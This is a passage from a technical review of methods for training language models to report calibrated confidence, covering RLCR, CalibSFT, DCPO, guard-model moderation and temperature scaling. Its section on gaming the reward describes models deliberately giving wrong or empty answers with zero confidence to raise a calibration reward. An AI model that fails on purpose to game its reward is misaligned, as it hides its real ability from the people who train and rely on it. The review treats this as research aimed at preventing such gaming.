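| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so stating a confidence of $p$ gives the highest expected reward, $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance. Damani and colleagues prove both results, so in principle calibration doesn't reduce accuracy.

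The theorem describes the best possible behavior, and training may not reach it. The RLCR reward also gives little incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.0003 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 90% to 91% adds 0.01 to the expected correctness reward and 0.018 to the expected RLCR reward.

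### What the training achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues prepared 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the paragraphs often left the answer uncertain. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. A program marked an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly.

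The table compares RLCR with the correctness reward, and with a more expensive solution that trains a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first one's answer is right:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
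| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The 0.9-percentage-point drop in accuracy is well within chance for a test of 1,000 questions. The ECE of 0.03 is about what a perfectly calibrated model would show on a test of that size with ten bins. Discrimination improved less. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while a constant forecast of 62.1% would have scored 0.235.

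On the six other datasets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, the ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of the model trained with the correctness reward, but still far too high for anyone to take the stated confidence literally. Averages can also hide cases where confidence matches accuracy by luck. On a common-sense test that every version answered about 90% correctly, the overconfident model looked well calibrated because it gave 85% to 100% confidence on every question.

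In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy, 72.7% against 72.9%. Here, the second model was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

Accuracy did fall in one version, which first learned to imitate 500 examples containing uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and was then trained with RLCR. On mathematics, its ECE fell to 0.08, but on five other datasets it answered only 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for the correctness reward. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Instructing it not to give arbitrary numbers as final answers raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of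 the loss came from a tendency to answer with numbers, learned from mathematics problems.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's effect on calibration also varied by model. It cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on the newer Qwen3-8B.

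### How a model can game the reward

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it guarantees honesty only for events that the forecaster does not influence, such as the weather. A language model influences whether its answer is correct, so it can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

In the extreme case, the reward has no term for correctness. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, and it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all 0.

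Adding a correctness reward does not always prevent this, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier term in RLCR. The best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ is then

$$p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. At $p=0.3$, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.12, while a deliberate failure with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues call such behavior confidence reward hacking. If the developer instead adds the logarithmic score to the correctness reward, failing on purpose pays for every question with a chance below about 65%.

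They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different rewards and compared accuracy by difficulty. These are the results for a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack a passage needed for the answer:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
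| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, because hard questions more often fall below the threshold. Training on the logarithmic score alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The formula shows when a model would get a higher reward by failing deliberately, but not whether it will learn to do so in training. On the BigMath set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On DeepMath, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. Damani and colleagues had similarly mixed results with the logarithmic score. On HotpotQA, accuracy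 was 59.5%, only slightly below RLCR's, but in a small guessing game with five options, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time.

Checks that would catch the courier's constant forecast can miss this kind of failure. A model that deliberately gets hard questions wrong and reports zero confidence predicts those outcomes perfectly, so its ECE, Brier score and AUROC can all improve. A calibration target for a system that chooses its own answers should therefore include a minimum accuracy. The best comparison is with the same model trained on a correctness reward, with results for hard questions reported separately.

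### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions are enough:

1. The honest confidence gives the highest expected reward, which requires $c\,f'(c)+(1-c)\,g'(c)=0$.
2. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises.
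3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

To see why, let $V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$ be the expected reward for an honest attempt. The first condition implies that the slope of $V$ is $f(p)-g(p)$, and the second implies that this gap never shrinks as $p$ rises. If the gap is nonnegative at $p=0$, it is therefore nonnegative for every $p$, so a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

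RLCR just meets the third condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier term is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails the condition. The logarithmic score fails it at any weight because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. Developers can fix this by limiting the range of confidences. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of 1/203, the logarithmic reward meets the condition, and Tan and colleagues found no sign of gaming at that weight.

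They also prove that every safe reward is equivalent, up to two constants, to an average over exams with different penalties for wrong answers.

Many rewards meet the conditions, but they differ in how they penalize misstated confidence. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. One alternative gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019. Stating 80% is still best, but a model that cannot judge its chances exactly loses less reward by understating its confidence than by overstating it.

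Across three small models, rewards that punish overconfidence more tended to produce less overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to that under the correctness reward, but in their DeepMath results the alternative above cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%. This may be partly because that reward gives the model little incentive to try. A 40% chance of being right is worth 0.09 under it, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under the correctness reward.

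### Training the confidence without rewarding the answer

A developer can also avoid gaming by training only the stated confidence, so that the reward does not directly influence the choice of answer. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained for correctness, applying the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69.

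Rewarding Doubt, a method that Stangel and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats the confidence as a bet and pays

$$R=\begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The method then rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Before rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Under RLCR, the penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 over the same range, so the logarithmic reward penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more heavily.

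*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) splits diagnosis between two roles played by one language model. The first reads what is known about a patient and names the most likely disease, with a confidence from 0 to 10. The second uses that disease and confidence to decide whether to order another test or settle on a diagnosis. Training alternated between three goals: naming the right disease, stating a calibrated confidence with the Rewarding Doubt reward, and reaching a correct diagnosis with few expensive tests.

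The study used the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, and kept some for testing. Training lowered the ECE of the suspected diagnoses from 0.069 to 0.037 and raised their accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%. The average cost of tests per patient fell from $1,522 to $1,296. The separate effect of the calibration reward is unclear, because the study did not compare the full system with one lacking only that reward.

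Every patient in the data had one of the four diseases, and the model had this information. In an emergency department, many people with abdominal pain have something else, so a confidence of 8 out of 10 would be too high there even if it was correct in the study. The records also contain only the tests that doctors ordered, so the system could learn to skip unnecessary tests but not to add others.

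Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, calibrate the confidence without reinforcement learning. When a language model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. ConfTuner takes the probabilities $w_i$ of the numbers 0 to 100 and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

the average squared error over all the confidences that the model might have written. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The answer is already fixed when the calculation starts, so a wrong answer brings no advantage.

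In one study, three models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA, whereas in a separate study, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) reduced the base version's ECE on that dataset to 0.03. The two studies used different prompts and question formats, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the first study's kind of fine-tuning can leave a model far from the optimum.

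### Confidence before and after reasoning

All of these methods produce one confidence, but a reasoning model could give two. Before it starts, it can estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, and afterwards it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *CALIBER* trains both, against different targets. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.6 in every attempt, while the target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other four. Each confidence is scored by squared error, and the total reward also includes correctness.

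The researchers, at the company Cohere, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They also tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science. The ECE figures for the two-confidence method refer to the second confidence:

| Reward | ECE, mathematics (7B) | ECE, GPQA (7B) | ECE, mathematics (30B) | ECE, GPQA (30B) | Accuracy, GPQA (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
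| Correctness | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.162 | 0.400 | 59.9% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.029 | 0.130 | 42.8% |
| Two confidences | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 58.0% |

RLCR's accuracy on GPQA at 30 billion parameters is a reason not to rely on the theorem. It was 17 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward and 11 lower than before RLCR training. On mathematics, its accuracy stayed within a point of the correctness reward's. The mathematics results probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report. They did not use GPQA for that choice.

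Another version was trained with the targets swapped, to test whether the targets matter or just the presence of two confidences. On mathematics, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated at 7 billion parameters and much worse at 30 billion. On all three datasets outside mathematics, the matched targets gave a lower ECE for both models.

The second confidence responds slightly to the reasoning. On those three datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 4 when it was wrong.

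### Models that use only a few confidence values

When the Cohere researchers used all the rewards from the start, the model soon gave only a handful of different values for the first confidence, and this never improved. They had to train the first confidence alone for up to 400 steps before adding the other rewards.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, finds a similar problem in the single confidences of other methods and traces it to how the models stated confidence before training. Three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and most of their wrong answers also had high confidence. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE, but the model still used only a few confidence values. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its accuracy fell by 39.1%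 and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually does. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence $c_i$, let $u_i$ be the expected calibration reward for stating it, and let $J$ be the average reward over everything the model might state. The push that training gives to $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Training barely pushes the model towards a confidence value that it almost never states, however well calibrated that value would be. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% once in ten attempts, training pushes it towards 30% about 90 times as strongly as if it does so once in a thousand. In the rarer case, only about 3% of batches of 32 responses will contain the calibrated value.

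ConfTuner computes its loss over all confidence values at once, so the loss doesn't depend on which values are sampled. But the loss has the same form, so training raises the probability of a rarely used value just as weakly, which might help explain why ConfTuner improved Qwen so little.

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole range before reinforcement learning begins. It has three steps:

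1. Generate 50 responses to each training question, and give each response a target halfway between the share of right answers for that question and its own result. If 40% are right, for example, the right responses get 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, and the average is still 0.4.
2. Select equally many responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
3. Train the model to state the target confidence in all the selected responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answers only of the right ones.

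The researchers then applied five reinforcement learning methods to Qwen3-8B, with and without this preparation. The table shows two of them, averaged over eight mathematics datasets and eight others:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |
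| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.81 | 0.240 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.143 | 0.87 | 0.189 | 0.74 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods on both groups of datasets. Average accuracy rose slightly, unlike in the earlier RLCR experiment that began with imitation. CalibSFT alone was not enough on the datasets outside mathematics, where its ECE was 0.255 and its AUROC was lower than before any training.

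RLCR raised AUROC on the paper's own mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82, so the paper goes too far in claiming that RLCR on its own only moves confidence among a few values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the concentration on a few values could explain why RLCR had helped Qwen3-8B less than older models on HotpotQA.

### Calibration to an answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers tested their own models and graded the answers with an answer key, a mathematics program or another language model. Training calibrates a model's confidence to those grades. If a program rejects 5% of right answers because their wording differs from the key, a model that is always right will learn to report 95% confidence. Damani and colleagues reduced such grading errors by keeping only mathematics problems with numerical answers, but many questions people ask have no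 answer that a program could mark.

None of the studies compared confidence with outcomes from everyday use, such as whether a customer's problem was solved or a piece of code worked, and none set a tolerance for calibration error. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that confidence trained on one kind of question can be poorly calibrated on another. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the two models trained with two confidences were right about 5% of the time. The smaller model had an ECE of 0.30 and the larger 0.40.

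The models were also small, with about 2 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models may judge their own answers better, but they may also find ways to game a reward that smaller models don't find. Damani and colleagues suspect that gaming depends on both model size and the data, so the absence of gaming in a small model is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

A company that installs such a model therefore has to test the model on the company's own questions. If staff grade 400 answers for which the model stated similar confidence, and about half are right, they can reliably detect a gap of about 7 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. That would reveal errors as large as those on the unfamiliar benchmarks, and staff could use the same graded answers to fit a recalibration function.

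## Language models used as classifiers: accuracy against calibration

A language model that sorts messages into "safe" and "unsafe" does not have to write out a confidence. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities, so the probability of the token that states the label can serve as its confidence at no extra cost:

$$C = P(y_d \mid x,\, y_{<d}).$$

Here $y_d$ is the decision token, $x$ is the message with its instructions, and $y_{<d}$ is everything the model wrote before the label, including any reasoning. Companies use such "guard models" to screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. An operator can act on the confident labels and pass the doubtful cases to a person or a larger model.

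### How overconfidence empties the review queue

Suppose a review costs €1 and a wrong label that nobody catches costs €10. A review is then worth its price if the chance of an error is above 10%, so the operator reviews every message with a confidence below 0.9. Two invented guard models give the same labels to 1,000 messages but report different confidences:

| Messages | Number | Correctly labelled | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
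|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 686 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Doubtful | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Both models are right 89.6% of the time. Model A is calibrated and sends the 300 doubtful messages to review, where staff correct 90 errors. The other 14 get through, and the total cost is €440. Model B sends nothing to review, so all 104 errors get through and cost €1,040. Its confidences still rank the messages correctly, and a threshold of 0.98 would send the same 300 messages to review, but the operator can find that threshold only by checking outcomes.

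Real guard models resemble model B. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on public datasets. Even the best had an average ECE of 14.4 percentage points on users' messages and 11.4 on chatbots' replies, and several gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%. The error also depended heavily on the dataset. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9 points on one set of messages and 68 on another.

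### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, 2026) compares two ways of training a classifier. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right label and minimizes the logarithmic loss on the decision token. Reinforcement learning, here with the common algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model reason before it gives a label and rewards it if the label is correct.

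The models were Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Yaldiz and colleagues trained them on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and separately on 500 messages from OpenAI's moderation dataset. OpenBookQA and XSTest tested the same skills on unfamiliar data. These are the results for the largest model, with ECE in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy, before training | ECE | Accuracy, supervised | ECE | Accuracy, correctness reward | ECE |
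|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 16.8 | 81.3% | 6.0 | 83.8% | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6% | 7.2 | 91.8% | 4.3 | 94.4% | 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8% | 17.3 | 88.1% | 3.9 | 88.8% | 10.7 |
| XSTest | 83.6% | 15.5 | 86.8% | 6.8 | 86.2% | 13.5 |

As on HotpotQA, the ECE after reinforcement learning is close to the error rate on every dataset, and it fell mostly because the model made fewer mistakes.

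Reinforcement learning's accuracy lead over supervised training shrank as the models grew. Averaged over the four datasets, the lead was 5.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 2.2 at 4 billion and 1.3 at 8 billion.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of reasoning, because all the supervised models answered directly and all the reinforcement-learning models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues also used test-set results to choose which stage of training to report, which probably overstates the performance of all the trained models.

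### Why the decision token carries no doubt

Two further experiments suggest that the reasoning matters a great deal. Yaldiz and colleagues generated 64 responses to each training question with the untrained models and recorded the probability of the decision token. This probability was above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses on CommonsenseQA and 94.6% to 99.8% on the moderation data, depending on the model.

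They then replaced the model's reasoning about one question with its reasoning about another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the label that the new reasoning supported in at least 92% of cases, again with a confidence close to 1. The decision token copies a conclusion already in the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the text points to a label and is only weak evidence that the label is right.

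The doubt lies in which reasoning the model happens to produce. Its overall probability for a label is an average over all the reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,r).$$

If 70 of 100 attempts to classify an input end in "unsafe" and 30 end in "safe", the average probability of "unsafe" is about 70%, yet each attempt shows near 100% confidence in its own answer. An operator can estimate the average by generating many responses, but this multiplies the compute needed for every decision, and the result may still need recalibration.

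Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fails because there are no calibrated responses for it to reinforce. Models that state their confidence as a number had a similar problem because their responses lacked variety. But variety alone would not help here, because a correctness reward is the same whether the model gives the right label a probability of 60% or 99%. Yaldiz and colleagues note in their appendix that training would raise a calibrated probability of 70% whenever the label was rewarded.

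### A different loss for one token

Their remedy applies the usual reinforcement learning to every token except the decision token, which gets a loss of its own:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}}-\lambda\sum_{c} q(c)\,\log P(c\mid x,y_{<d}).$$

The sum runs over the $K$ possible labels. If the model's label is right, the target $q$ is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. If it is wrong, $q$ is $1/K$ for every label, which pulls the model's confidence down towards an even split across the labels. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.001, controls the strength of the pull.

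Training a wrong answer towards the right label would be the more obvious choice. But the model could then write an argument for "safe" and end with "unsafe", and the reward for the reasoning would no longer match its conclusion. The even split avoids this at a price. For a label with probability $p$ of being right, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K},$$

which is above $p$. With two labels and $p=0.7$, the model learns to report 0.85. On average it stays overconfident by half its error rate, which for the largest model on the moderation data is 5.8 points. The measured ECE was 7.1, so most of the remaining error could come from the target itself.

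The full results compare this loss with the ordinary correctness reward:

| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, modified loss | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 73.7% | 73.7% | 24.4 | 16.0 |
| | 4B | 81.8% | 79.2% | 17.0 | 12.9 |
| | 8B | 83.8% | 82.4% | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 86.2% | 88.3% | 11.5 | 5.3 |
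| | 4B | 92.8% | 93.7% | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| | 8B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 87.8% | 88.6% | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| | 4B | 89.0% | 89.6% | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| | 8B | 88.8% | 88.5% | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| | 4B | 87.8% | 87.6% | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| | 8B | 86.2% | 88.7% | 13.5 | 6.4 |

ECE fell in all 12 comparisons, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. The supervised models were still better calibrated in nine of the 12. A stronger pull improved calibration on familiar questions but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. With $\lambda=0.005$, the smallest model's ECE fell to 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA, with almost the same accuracy, but rose to 9.6 on OpenBookQA.

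On the moderation data, ordinary recalibration gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the modified loss alone. Yaldiz and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to the confidences of the models trained with the correctness reward, which reduced their ECE to between 4.1 and 4.9 points. Combining isotonic regression with the modified loss gave 2.8 to 3.8 points.

The modified loss has another advantage, which matters more for a review queue. On the moderation data, the smallest model's confidence barely separated right labels from wrong ones after ordinary reinforcement learning. The last column below estimates the errors left if staff correctly review the 20% of messages with the lowest confidence. It assumes that the doubt scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width:

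| Training (1.7B, OpenAI Moderation) | Wrong labels before review | AUROC | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 16.3% | 0.78 | about 8% |
| Correctness reward | 12.2% | 0.57 | about 9% |
| Modified loss | 11.5% | 0.78 | about 5% |

The supervised model makes a third more mistakes than the model trained with the correctness reward, but it would have slightly fewer left after review. The modified loss brought no such gain at 8 billion parameters, where the AUROC was 0.77 with or without it.

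### When the outcome itself is random

Moderators often disagree about borderline messages, so the label counted as correct can depend partly on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO produces overconfidence when outcomes are partly random, even if the reward is a proper scoring rule. Their models stated the probability of a random event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome.

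The cause is a step in which GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the event has a true probability of 70%, and half the responses in a group say 70% and half say 80%. All of them face the same outcome:

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for saying 70% | Reward for saying 80% | 80% against the group average | After the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
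| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.223 | +0.067 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −1.609 | −0.203 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −0.611 | −0.639 | −0.014 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training correctly moves the model away from 80%. The division makes the rare large penalty count no more than the frequent small gain, so training moves the model towards 80% and then, for the same reason, to 90% and beyond.

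The fix is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, this cut the ECE from 23.9 points to 0.2 and raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82, with accuracy unchanged at 75%. Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. There the change cut the ECE from 29.2 points to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 67% to 68%. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms without this division, did about as well. The gap on the gene data may be somewhat exaggerated, because the GRPO model came from a late stage of training, long after its validation reward had begun to fall.

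This fix would not have rescued the moderation models trained with a correctness reward, which ignores confidence however the algorithm scales it.

### Whether the two goals conflict

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation, which they call a "fundamental gradient conflict". They claim that for an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. If responses with higher confidence are more often right, as they assume, training for accuracy favours those responses and raises the average confidence, which is already too high.

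An example shows both the merit and the weakness of this argument. Half of a model's responses have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 70% confidence and are right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 55%. Training could lower average confidence to 75% by increasing the share of less confident responses to three-quarters, but accuracy would fall to 47.5%. Under the proof, this counts as better calibration because confidence is still compared with the original accuracy of 55%. Measured against the new accuracy, the gap grows from 25 points to 27.5.

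The conflict in the average disappears without that simplification. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by at most one point, so it cannot widen the gap. The argument does establish that a calibration signal can do damage if it influences which answer the model gives.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, prevents this by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence as a number. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward affects only the confidence. The second reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. This is the same kind of target as in CalibSFT, halfway between the group's share of right answers and the response's own result.

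They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards and averaged the results over five mathematics tests and three programming tests:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, programming | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 37.2 | 51.4% | 28.7 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9 | 48.2% | 18.6 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8 | 51.5% | 17.5 |

The model trained for correctness reached 60.4% in mathematics when it wasn't asked for its confidence, so DCPO only matched its accuracy. Most of DCPO's gain over RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the correctness reward, was in accuracy. But about 60% of their accuracy gap in mathematics comes from two competition exams with 30 problems each, and both methods scored 90.2% on the larger MATH-500 test. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for the split by removing it from their own method, which lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to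 25.8 points.

The confidence reward encourages exaggeration because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. If 60% of the answers to a question are right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. A model that cannot tell them apart earns the most reward by always stating 0.8. Using only the share of right answers in the group as the target would avoid this, but in the experiments it gave a higher ECE, 20.9 points.

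### Temperature scaling

An operator who cannot retrain the model can still recalibrate it with temperature scaling. For raw scores $z_k$ and a temperature $T$, the corrected probability of label $k$ is

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing every score by the same positive number $T$ doesn't change which score is largest, so the chosen label and the accuracy stay the same. The operator picks the $T$ that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled cases. For one image classifier with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues lowered the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points this way.

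For model B in the review example, the best temperature is about 2.3, which lowers 0.999 to 0.95 and 0.97 to 0.82. Neither new value is exactly right, but the 300 doubtful messages fall below 0.9 again and go to review.

Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit $T$ resemble those the model will classify later. This assumption often fails for guard models, because people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests. On the dataset where Llama-Guard had an ECE of 68 points, it was probably wrong about roughly two-thirds of the messages. No temperature can correct its calibration there, because the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 50%. Isotonic regression showed a similar weakness in the study by Yaldiz and colleagues. After they fitted it on OpenAI's moderation data, the smallest model trained with the correctness reward had an ECE of 4.8 points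 on that data and 12.8 on XSTest.

Confidences that are all near 1 are a problem if the small differences between them are unrelated to whether the labels are right. If a two-label classifier gives every message a confidence of 0.999 and 90% of its labels are right, a temperature of about 3.1 lowers every confidence to 0.9. The confidences are then calibrated, but the operator can only review everything or nothing. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes the order of the messages, so checking the AUROC first shows whether the scaled confidences can produce a useful review queue.

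The operator should also apply the temperature only to the decision token's scores, after the model has finished reasoning. Raising it for every token changes the reasoning and therefore the answers, and may not make the output more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy language model for which a higher temperature at each step lowers the entropy, a measure of variety. This can happen when a rare first word has only one possible continuation, because the model chooses that word more often at a higher temperature.

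### When the trade-off is inherent

Accuracy and calibration do conflict if the model draws its label at random from its own probabilities, as it does during reinforcement learning. Suppose "unsafe" has a 70% chance of being right. A model that gives it a probability of $s$ and draws at random is right with probability

$$0.7s+0.3(1-s)=0.3+0.4s.$$

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, one of which is correct 70% of the time, and samples that label with probability $s$. With the calibrated value, $s=0.7$, it is right 58% of the time, and with $s=1$ it is right 70% of the time. A reward for correctness therefore favours complete certainty.

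The conflict disappears if the operator always takes the most probable label, because accuracy then depends only on which probability is largest. On OpenAI's moderation data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the correctness reward and then recalibrated with isotonic regression had an ECE of 4.1 points. If the operator keeps the model's labels and uses the recalibrated score only as a confidence, accuracy stays at 88.8%. The supervised model had an ECE of 3.9 points and an accuracy of 88.1%. Most of the trade-off in the original comparison therefore came from the training method, at least on data like that used for the correction.

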